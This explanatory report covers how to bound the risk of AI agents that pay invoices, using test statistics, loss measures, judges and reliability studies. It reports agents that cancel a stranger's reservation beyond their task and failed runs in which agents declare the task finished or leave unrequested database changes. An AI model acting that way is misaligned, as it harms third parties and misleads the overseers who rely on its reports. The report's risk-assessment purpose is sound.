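# Bounding the operational risk of AI agents before they carry out business tasks

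## What a risk bound for an AI agent says

A risk bound for an AI agent is an upper limit, with a stated level of confidence, on how often the agent will cause harm or how much that harm will cost. A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers might ask for 95% confidence that at most one invoice in 1,000 will result in a wrong payment. Whether anyone can honestly give such a bound has started to matter in practice as agents go from answering questions to changing records and moving money.

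An agent here is a language model with software around it that lets it work through a task in steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, and the software turns the plan into an action, such as a database search or a call to a payment service, and returns the result to the model. Unlike a chatbot that answers a single question, an agent repeats this loop until it finishes the task or the software stops it.

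A hypothetical company receives 50,000 supplier invoices a year and gives them to an agent. For each invoice, the agent takes about ten actions, such as reading the invoice, finding the purchase order, checking that the goods arrived and looking up the supplier's bank details, and then pays. A run is one complete attempt at one invoice. The agent may pay at most 5,000 dollars per invoice, and the company will tolerate at most one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices, or 50 a year. Real purchasing work is similar. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) analysed a multinational firm's purchasing log of 251,734 cases, in which the average case took about six recorded events and the longest took 990.

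### Execution and advice

Suppose the agent matches an invoice to its order and finds that the company owes 4,200 dollars. It can give this result as advice to a clerk, who decides whether to release the payment, or it can release the payment itself. The second option makes the job an execution task, meaning one in which the agent itself changes records, money or systems.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which describes how a global bank compared ten agent products, draws the line in the same place. Under the bank's definition, agentic AI must change the state of other systems. Ali and colleagues attribute the added risk to these changes, because errors spread into records and later decisions. Products already in use fall on both sides of the line. PYMNTS reports in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still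 No Final Say* that an agent from the software company Coupa assembled 2,395 payments worth 20.1 million dollars in its first five weeks in production. The agent only prepares the payments, and a person or a separate system must still approve their release before any money moves.

Bad advice from an agent does little harm if a clerk catches it, but once an agent has made a wrong payment, the money may be hard to recover. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, explains that under US commercial law a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure in advance. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

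However, the clerk is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. The market research firm IDC warns, in Cyprus Mail's *Businesses urged to rethink human oversight as AI takes on finance tasks* (2026), that staff who review a system that has run smoothly for a long time grow less alert and approve its decisions without proper scrutiny. If people approve an agent's advice out of habit, an agent that only advises carries much of the risk of one that acts on its own.

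### Operational risk and failure probability

Banks call the risk of such losses operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, part of the international rules on bank capital, defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier and the right one sues, the definition covers the mistaken payment and the loss from the lawsuit, but not the loss of customers who leave after reading about it in the newspapers.

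Operational risk depends on how often things go wrong and how much each event costs. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes managing this risk as reducing both. The distinction matters for agents because many written controls address only the size or authority of a transaction. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists the risk that an agent executes transactions outside its approval thresholds. But a 4,200-dollar payment to the wrong supplier is a loss even if it is within the threshold.

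The basic quantity for the frequency part is the failure probability, which is the chance that a run, drawn from the conditions in which the agent will work, ends in an outcome the company has defined as harmful. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so the company has to infer it from a limited number of runs. The method of inference leads to several statements that people often confuse.

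### Four different statements

Say the company tries the agent on a random sample of 2,000 past invoices, with the payment service disconnected, and finds one wrong payment.

The observed failure rate is one in 2,000, or 0.5 per 1,000, which is half the tolerance. However, this rate describes only those 2,000 runs, and the agent's true rate could be higher. An agent with a true rate of two wrong payments per 1,000, double what the company allows, would still do this well in about one test out of eleven.

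An upper bound on the failure probability takes that possibility into account. It is the highest true probability at which a result this good would not be improbable. For one failure in 2,000 runs, the standard calculation at 95% confidence (its formulas are given in the discussion of test runs) gives a bound of about 2.4 per 1,000. The observed rate is half the tolerance, but the upper bound from the same test is more than twice the tolerance, because the company hasn't run enough tests to rule out a failure probability that high.

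The 95% means that if the company repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, the limit it computed would be at or above the true failure probability in at least 95% of the repetitions. It does not mean that 95% of invoices are safe, or that this agent has a 95% chance of being acceptable. The limit holds only for invoices like those in the sample. Ali and colleagues recommend a related measure, a 95% interval around the success rate over repeated runs, for banks that compare agent products.

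A bound on average loss is an amount of money. If no wrong payment can exceed 5,000 dollars, a failure probability of one in 1,000 limits the average loss to 5 dollars per invoice, or 250,000 dollars a year. With the 2.4 per 1,000 from the test, the limit rises to about 12 dollars per invoice, or close to 600,000 dollars a year. These figures assume that every failure loses the full 5,000 dollars, and they leave out late fees, staff time and legal fees. Because they limit only the average, losses in a single year can exceed them.

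A limit on average loss does not determine how often the agent fails. Fifty wrong payments of 5,000 dollars and 5,000 wrong payments of 50 dollars both cost 250,000 dollars, but in the second case the agent gets one invoice in ten wrong. A finance director who cares only about the total might accept either, but the suppliers would not. Ali and colleagues include both expected loss and the cost of human oversight in their formula for the net value of an automated workflow, and hypothesize that in financial services these two terms often outweigh the rest.

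A proof that an event cannot happen is a different kind of statement, because it involves no sample or confidence level. Suppose the payment service rejects any payment that would take an invoice's total above 5,000 dollars, and the agent has no other way to move money. Then, provided the check works as written, no run can exceed the limit, whatever text the model produces. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) distinguishes capability, which requires only that at least one execution reach the goal, from reliability, which requires every step that turns reasoning into action to obey the rules. A failure rate falls between "at least one" and "every", since it measures how often runs fail. A proof covers only the event it rules out, so the check on the amount does nothing about the 4,200 dollars that went to the wrong supplier.

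| Statement | Invoice agent | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 0.5 wrong payments per 1,000 in the test | Correct scoring of the test runs |
| Upper bound on failure probability | At most 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence | Test invoices that resemble live ones |
| Bound on average loss | At most about 12 dollars per invoice, with 95% confidence | The same, plus a firm ceiling on each loss |
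| Proof of impossibility | No invoice costs more than 5,000 dollars in payments | A correct check that the agent cannot bypass |

Ali and colleagues propose that a product should fail if its test runs show any irreversible action outside its permissions. This is a sensible rule for rejecting products. A product that passes took no such action in the runs tested, but the upper bound on the probability that it will take one is still above zero, so the easiest mistake is to treat a pass as proof that it never will.

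### Why ordinary software approval fits badly

A conventional payment program follows a rule written by a programmer, such as paying if the invoice, the order and the delivery note agree. A reviewer can read the rule, test it on some awkward cases and expect the program to behave the same way next week. Pal and Bhattacharya write that the next state in such a system is effectively a function of the current state. An agent differs from such a program in several ways.

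An AI agent's outputs vary between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a fixed set of 500 programming tasks, repeating each set-up ten times. The best and worst repetitions of one set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. The variation persisted at "temperature 0", a setting that should in theory remove the randomness from the model's choice of words. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, points out that two runs with nearly the same success rate can have different outcomes on many individual tasks. An agent may therefore pay an invoice correctly in the test and get the same invoice wrong in live use. For companies that rent their model, the version behind the hosted service can also change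 at any time, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) mention in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, their study of 584 coding runs.

A bound is still possible when an agent's behaviour varies between runs. But because of that variation, one successful trial of each test case proves very little, and any guarantee about the agent's own behaviour has to be statistical.

A harder problem is that nobody can list everything the agent might do. Reid and colleagues note that risk assessors conventionally expect a full list of a system's activities before approval, and that no such list exists for an agent with a broad remit. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* (an API is the interface through which one program instructs another) describes a case from Melbourne. A man asked his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a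 reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, and then could not undo it. A reviewer listing a booking assistant's possible actions would probably have included "book", "cancel" and "join waiting list", but not cancelling a stranger's reservation.

The agent also has no written program that states its decision rule. Its instructions are ordinary prose, and its behaviour comes from a network of numerical weights that no reviewer can read as a rule. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, observes that no formal model of the agent exists in advance, and that exhaustive verification of a modern language model is computationally infeasible. For ordinary code, testers can measure what share of the program's statements their tests have exercised. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted equivalent for agents,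 so testers cannot easily tell when they have done enough. A random sample of runs partly solves this problem, because its size determines how tight a statistical bound can be, but it does not help with kinds of invoice that the sample never contained.

US bank supervisors have so far left the matter open. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) describes how banks usually treat statistical models. They validate a model, generally before first use, then compare its outputs with real outcomes and continue to monitor it. The guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic, rule-based software, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Banks must rely on their own risk management for these systems. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks and jointly issued the guidance, announced that the agencies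 plan to request information on banks' use of agentic AI.

### Three routes to a guarantee

One way to bound an agent's risk is to run it many times on tasks drawn from the conditions it will face, count the failures and compute an upper limit on the failure rate. This works even if the company cannot see inside the model. It gets expensive when failures are rare, because the test then needs many more runs, and the limit depends on live work resembling the test.

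Another option is to restrict when the agent may act. A gate outside the agent lets some invoices through and refers the rest to a person. Pal and Bhattacharya propose such a gate for purchasing, which refers a case to a person if the log holds too few similar cases, if the next step varied across past cases, or if a lot of money is at stake. Any bound then applies to the invoices the agent completes alone, and staff must spend time on the rest.

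The remaining approach is to leave the model as it is and prove properties of the system around it, as with the check on the payment amount. If every payment request must pass that check, the proof covers even paths that have never been observed, because the check blocks a forbidden payment however the agent arrived at it. Software that only monitors runs cannot prove anything about paths it has not observed, as Koohestani acknowledges.

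The routes work better together. The limit of 12 dollars per invoice required both a failure probability from testing and a ceiling of 5,000 dollars from a check on payments.

The strongest case against execution by agents is that nobody can bound what an agent will do, so organisations will not, and should not, let one execute business tasks. Reid and colleagues report something close to this from risk assessors who decline to authorise behaviour they cannot characterise. Yet in an IDC survey reported by Cyprus Mail, 24% of organisations already had agents in production in finance, though 70 to 74% of finance respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions. The argument's premise and conclusion need separate tests, because either could be false while the other is true. A sound bound might exist for invoice payments but fail to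 persuade the assessors, and companies might let agents pay invoices without any bound.

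## Writing the claim: what counts as failure, under which conditions, and how much is tolerable

The claim "at most one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices" is incomplete, because two people could test the same agent against it and reach opposite conclusions. They might disagree about whether a late payment is wrong, whether fraudulent invoices belong in the test, or whether a 50-dollar error counts as much as a 5,000-dollar one. The company has to settle these points before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to settle them in the agent's favour.

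In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks, from a reliability claim, which concerns failures in future use under stated conditions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such claims in finance. The form records how independently the agent works, its setting, the actions it may and may not take, the controls around it, and the changes that void the claim. The form does not require a failure probability. To get one, the invoice company must choose a unit, a definition of failure, a mix of cases and a measure of loss.

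### Action, run or year

One reason to count failures per action is that software that blocks forbidden payments also works action by action. Each test run also supplies about ten actions to observe, but these are not independent pieces of evidence, because if the agent misreads the supplier's name at the start, the mistake carries into the later actions.

To convert between actions and runs, the company can use the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of ten actions has a probability of at most p of being harmful, then

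P(run fails) ≤ 10 × p.

A tolerance of 0.001 per 10-action run therefore requires p to be at most 0.0001, or one harmful action in 10,000. This holds however the actions depend on each other, as long as every failed run contains at least one harmful action. If errors were independent, the exact failure probability would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about 0.0009996, so the union bound is only a slight overestimate. If errors cluster in the same runs, fewer runs fail and the requirement is stricter than necessary. Long runs need a much lower p. The longest case in Pal and Bhattacharya's purchasing log had 990 events, and in a run with that many actions, a p of 0.0001 guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 9.9%.

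A yearly figure, such as the 50 wrong payments the company will tolerate, suits a budget. A promise of no failures over a year is far more demanding. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over n future tasks. If runs fail independently with probability p, reliability is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of a year without a wrong payment, the agent would need a failure probability of about one in a million. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested agents that read hazard statements for chemicals. At the upper estimate for their best agent, 3.6% per case, at least one failure is more likely than not in just 19 cases.

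The run is the natural unit for invoices, because a supplier cares whether the company paid the invoice correctly, not how many database searches that took. Zhao adds that the claim must state where a task begins and ends, and how to count a task that the agent abandons or hands to a person. The claim must also make clear what the runs are a sample of, because ten runs on the same invoice are not a sample of ten invoices. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, submitted nine chemicals ten times each to three models and got 267 usable results, but put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267.

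### What counts as a failure, and who decides

A narrow definition of failure covers only payments that go to the wrong account, are for the wrong amount, repeat an earlier payment or cover goods that never arrived. A broad one might add late payments and skipped checks. Huo and colleagues argue for looking at the agent's whole sequence of steps, since many failures are visible only there. For example, an agent that pays the right account without checking the bank details got it right by luck and may pay the wrong account another time. The narrow definition is still better for a bound on loss, because a payment that is correct by luck loses no money. The company can count skipped checks separately as a warning sign.

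The claim also has to specify how to count referrals, the invoices that the agent hands to a clerk. If a referral never counts as a failure, an agent that refers every invoice has a failure rate of zero. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a similar problem in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, where agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The claim should therefore report both the agent's failure rate and the share of invoices it completes alone.

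Even with an exact definition of failure, someone or something has to decide whether a run meets it. Software testers call the procedure for deciding this an oracle, and they call the lack of a reliable one the oracle problem. A tester can often compare a conventional program's output with one expected answer, but Huo and colleagues point out that several answers may be acceptable for an agent. If a supplier delivers half an order, for example, the agent might reasonably pay half the invoice or hold all of it.

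One way to decide whether a run failed is to have a program check the final records. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that automatic graders had marked as failed and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. They found no wrong verdicts among the 24 runs where the grader checked business records by program. This is encouraging for invoices, since payments leave records, but 24 verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. The audit also included only runs marked as failed, so it did not measure how often graders pass a failed run, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety claim. A program can also miss the same problem the agent missed. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details in the company's database, the agent pays the fraudster and the program confirms that the account matches.

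Another option is to use a second language model as a judge, which is cheap and can read a whole run. *EverydayBench* (2026) planted 472 faults in agents' outputs, and three versions of the judge caught between 80.7% and 90.7% of them. The best version caught 85.8% of altered values, which resemble a wrong amount, and 90.8% of swapped names, which resemble a wrong supplier. It also flagged 11.7% of unaltered outputs.

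Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how such errors enter a bound. Let t be the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of correct runs that it flags by mistake. Then

judged failure rate = f + (t − f) × true failure rate.

With t = 0.907 and f = 0.117, the company would have to distinguish a flawless invoice agent, with a judged failure rate of 11.70%, from an agent exactly at the tolerance, with a rate of 11.78%. Feng and colleagues estimate t and f from a small set of runs that people have labelled, then tighten the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Their main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, and they acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. By their formula, people would need to label about 450,000 correct invoice runs to give a flawless agent a 50% chance of passing.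 Having people judge the test runs directly would be far less work.

A compromise is to have people review every run that the judge flags. This removes the false alarms, so f drops to zero and only the missed failures remain. To support a true rate of one in 1,000, the confirmed rate must then be below 0.907 per 1,000, and people would review about 12% of the runs.

The compromise depends on knowing how many of this particular agent's failures the judge catches. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on 35 coding agents with the results of running the code, and found that the judges accepted failed work more often when it came from stronger agents. When Li corrected for the judges' mistakes using error rates measured on an older version of an agent, the average error in comparing old and new versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A company that upgrades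 its agent therefore has to measure its judge's error rates again.

### Which invoices the claim covers

One way to describe operating conditions is the "operational envelope" defined in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026). It has five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subject areas it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and the agent's level of autonomy. Tuan and Sanyal derive the envelope from an industry ontology, which is a formal description of a field's concepts, roles and rules. For each regulation, their method generates at least one test in which the agent must apply the rule and one in which it must reject a violation, plus cases just above and below any numerical threshold.

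In their trial, tests generated this way covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented user personas. The method's advantage over simply asking a model for tests was not statistically significant. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform used in the study.

An envelope helps decide what the agent may do, and its tests can reach rare situations that a random sample would probably miss. Tuan and Sanyal would approve an agent that passes 95% of its scenarios, a threshold they call illustrative. But those scenarios are chosen to cover the rulebook, so the pass rate cannot be converted into a failure probability for live invoices without data on how often each situation occurs, which the envelope does not contain.

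*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds the frequencies to the ontology. In his example, an image classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which makes the true figure there 90.7%. Either tester could have reached it by weighting the results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

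The invoice company can do the same. Suppose it tests three kinds of invoice equally, because it wants to learn about the difficult ones, and then weights each failure rate by that kind's share of live invoices:

| Kind of invoice | Test runs | Wrong payments | Share of live invoices | Contribution per 1,000 live invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10,000 | 2 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Partial delivery | 10,000 | 20 | 9% | 0.18 |
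| Recently changed bank details | 10,000 | 200 | 1% | 0.20 |
| All | 30,000 | 222 | 100% | 0.56 |

The raw failure rate is 7.4 per 1,000, more than seven times the tolerance, but the weighted rate is 0.56 per 1,000. Both are observed rates, and an upper bound would be higher. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weighting to judged results. It estimates the judge's error rates separately for each class before combining them, since a judge may be good at routine cases and poor at unusual ones.

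Weighting works only if the company has tested every kind of invoice that matters and knows what share of the total each kind makes up. Wiesbrock recommends splitting classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. The result can be sensitive to small classes. If invoices with changed bank details rose from 1% to 4% of the total, replacing routine ones, the weighted rate would be about 1.15 per 1,000, and the agent would no longer meet the tolerance.

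When the mix of cases is uncertain, Tunctürk and colleagues give each class a range for its expected share. If m of M logged cases belong to a class, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number chosen to reflect how little the analyst knew beforehand. With s = 2 and a log of 50 invoices, none with changed bank details, the range is 0 to 3.8%, which is too wide to support the claim. With a year's log of 50,000 invoices, the uncertainty almost disappears.

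The average can also hide a high error rate in one group. In the table, the agent gets 2% of invoices with changed bank details wrong, and a better overall figure does not help the suppliers who sent them. Wiesbrock discusses an obstacle detector that meets its overall target although it misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate, and he concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. Invoices with changed bank details also need attention because fraudsters often ask companies to change a supplier's bank details, and they will send more such requests if they learn that the agent accepts them. The mix of past invoices cannot account for that increase, so the company needs a separate security assessment for deliberate attacks.

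### Measuring the loss

A limit on the failure probability treats all wrong payments alike, which suits suppliers. A finance director may be better served by a limit on average loss, here 250,000 dollars a year. A company that worries about bad years might prefer to limit a high quantile, such as the loss it will not exceed in 95% of years. If the agent is exactly at the tolerance, runs fail independently and every failure costs 5,000 dollars, this quantile is 62 wrong payments, or 310,000 dollars. Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst cases, is about 65 wrong payments, or roughly 326,000 dollars, for the worst 5% of years, so the choice of measure barely matters under these assumptions.

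The choice of loss measure matters a great deal when failures have a common cause. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, a screening agent run by Tuan and Sanyal missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Such a fault can recur for every name it affects. Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 wrong payments in one year out of twenty and none in the others. The average is still 50 a year, or 250,000 dollars. The 95% quantile is zero because 95% of years have no loss, but the average loss in the worst 5% of years is 5 million dollars.

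Conditional value-at-risk is therefore the best of these measures for a company that could not survive a very bad year, but it requires knowing how failures cluster over time, which a test on separate invoices does not show. A limit on how much the agent can pay out in a day is a more practical protection, and Hsu and colleagues include such caps among their controls.

All the figures so far rely on the 5,000-dollar limit. Without it, no number of test runs can bound the average loss. Suppose the company removes the limit, tries the agent on 2,000 invoices and loses nothing. An agent that loses 40 million dollars on one invoice in 40,000 would pass this test about 95% of the time, since (1 − 1/40,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.95, but its average loss would be 1,000 dollars per invoice, or 50 million dollars a year. If the rare loss were 400 million dollars, the test would be no more likely to detect it,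 and the average would be ten times higher. However many invoices the company tests without a loss, and whatever bound it then sets on the average, an agent could still exceed that bound through a failure that is rare enough to usually escape the test and expensive enough to dominate the average.

The company can only avoid this problem by assuming something about rare large losses. It could assume that the agent can never lose more than the account balance, which is safe but may give a bound too high to be useful. It could also assume that large losses follow the pattern of past ones, but the test contains no large losses to check this against. The payment limit is better than either assumption because software enforces it.

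The company has to choose the tolerance, because statistics cannot supply it. It might work backwards from what it can afford to lose. If that is 250,000 dollars a year, and each wrong payment loses 5,000 dollars, it can tolerate 50 wrong payments among 50,000 invoices, a rate of 0.001. Zhao argues that such a requirement should take account of the safeguards and recovery around the model. If staff reliably recovered half of the money from wrong payments, the same budget would allow twice as many wrong payments. The error rate of the clerks who now do the work is another sensible reference point, if the company has measured it.

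### The invoice claim in full

> With 95% confidence, at most one run in 1,000 ends in a wrong payment. A run is one attempt at one supplier invoice. It starts when the agent receives the invoice and ends when the agent pays it, refers it to a clerk or stops. A payment is wrong if it goes to an account that the supplier has not confirmed, differs from the amount owed, repeats an earlier payment, or pays for goods that the company did not receive. Late payments and referrals are not failures, but the company reports how many invoices the agent completes alone. A clerk judges every test run from the order, the delivery note and bank details that the supplier has confirmed by telephone. The claim covers invoices in the same mix as last year's, when 90% were routine, 9% involved partial deliveries and 1% had recently changed bank details. It does not cover deliberate attacks on the agent. It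 applies to the tested version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and lapses after twelve months or when any of these change. The payment service blocks any payment that would take an invoice's total above 5,000 dollars. At 50,000 invoices a year, the company therefore expects to lose at most 250,000 dollars a year to wrong payments, before late fees, staff time and legal costs.

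## Measuring whether the agent behaves consistently enough to characterise

The invoice claim limits how often the agent may fail, but it does not specify which invoices the agent fails on or whether it would fail on the same ones again. Two agents that each pay one invoice in 1,000 wrongly can differ in both respects, and the company would need different safeguards for them.

### Success in all of k runs

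To tell such agents apart, testers run each task several times and count how often all the runs succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines this score, pass^k, as the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If each run has the same probability p of success, the score is p^k.

An agent can succeed in 90% of its runs in different ways. If it has a 90% chance on every task and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all of eight runs on about 43% of tasks (0.9^8). If it always fails the same 10% of tasks and always completes the rest, it succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of tasks. An agent that always completes 80% of tasks and gets the other 20% right half the time also averages 90%, but it succeeds in all eight runs on about 80% of tasks.

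*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore computes the score for each task before averaging. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power would give 43% for all three agents. Even for a single task, raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives an estimate that is too high on average. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 0.9^8 gives 43%, but only nine of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain no failure, so the unbiased estimate is 20%.

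The pattern of errors matters to whoever approves the agent. Suppose the company's 50,000 invoices come from about 4,200 suppliers, who each send one a month, and the agent makes 50 wrong payments a year. If every invoice carries the same risk, about 50 suppliers get one wrong payment each. If the agent always misreads certain suppliers' invoices, about four suppliers get a wrong payment every month.

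The second pattern is worse for those four suppliers but easier for the company to fix, because it can find them and send their invoices to a clerk. When failures are scattered, there is no group to exclude, but the company could run the agent twice on each invoice and pay only if the results agree. This would catch nearly all the errors if the two runs go wrong independently. It would not help the four suppliers, because the second run would repeat the mistake.

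Repeating tasks is a poor way to estimate the overall failure rate, however. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu show that

variance of the measured success rate = (variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (M × N).

Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the measured rate) was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 0.025, about a third of the correct value.

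A company that can do 2,000 test runs learns most about the failure rate by testing 2,000 different invoices once each. It can then repeat the invoices that failed, and a sample of the others, to see whether the failures recur.

### Repeatability in business tasks

The largest set of repeated runs on office work comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave 18 models 507 tasks, such as refunding part of an order or granting an employee access to software, and ran each task 20 times. A program compared the final database with the correct one, and any missing or extra change counted as a failure.

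| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 | 358 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than one percentage point apart, but Astra's results were mixed on a quarter of the tasks and Kimi-K3's on four fifths. A company could use these results to list many of the tasks Astra can and cannot do, but the list for Kimi-K3 would be short. Some of the variation comes from the test itself, because a second language model played the customer and worded its messages differently each time. It is reasonable to include this variation because real customers also word their messages differently.

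Other tests also find a mixture of persistent and scattered failures. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them passed every time. Failures recurred on one class of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, where 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right in all three attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, which suits an approver because each group needs a different response.

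Failed runs also tend to look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed records, its last tool call had returned no explicit error, and it had declared the task finished. In 43% of the failed runs, the database contained a change nobody had asked for. A company that waits for its agent to report a problem would miss most failures of this kind.

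### The Princeton reliability study

Repeatability is one of several properties that a success rate does not show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power to define four dimensions of reliability. Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it copes with changed conditions, and predictability means that its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, means that the agent seldom breaks its rules and does limited harm when it does.

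The study measures these dimensions with twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1, where 1 is best:

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
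| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools sometimes fail, divided by the normal success rate (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when testers reword the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
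| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where low is 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1 |

For outcome consistency, a task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A task that fails all five times also scores 1, because the metric doesn't measure correctness. An early version of the study used a formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores online, explains the correction.

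Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which measures whether an agent is less confident when it is wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every invoice and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong ones.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because averaging would still give a high score to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

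The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and works with files. The other benchmark was τ-bench, with 26 airline-service tasks left after 24 with errors were dropped. Each agent attempted every task five times with the original instructions, and again with five rewordings of them. In a separate test, tools failed with a probability of 20%. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

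Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The scores on Princeton's tracker make it possible to see where the gains occurred:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
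| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Whether the overall gain in reliability is "small" depends on the scale. The gap to a perfect reliability score halved, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the gap to perfect accuracy shrank by about three quarters. Most of the reliability gain came from predictability. The evidence for stagnation is much stronger for consistency, which is almost the same for an agent that completes one task in six as for one that completes four in five.

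Some individual scores should worry an approver more than the average does. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where random confidence ratings would score 0.5. If the invoice agent scored the same, the company could not use its confidence to decide which payments to check. The highest compliance score was 0.99, which still means a violation in about one task in 100. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

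The robustness results are less worrying for invoice processing. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some succeeded up to a quarter less often when their instructions were reworded. That drop matters more for an agent that takes requests from staff in their own words than for one that receives the same written instructions with every invoice.

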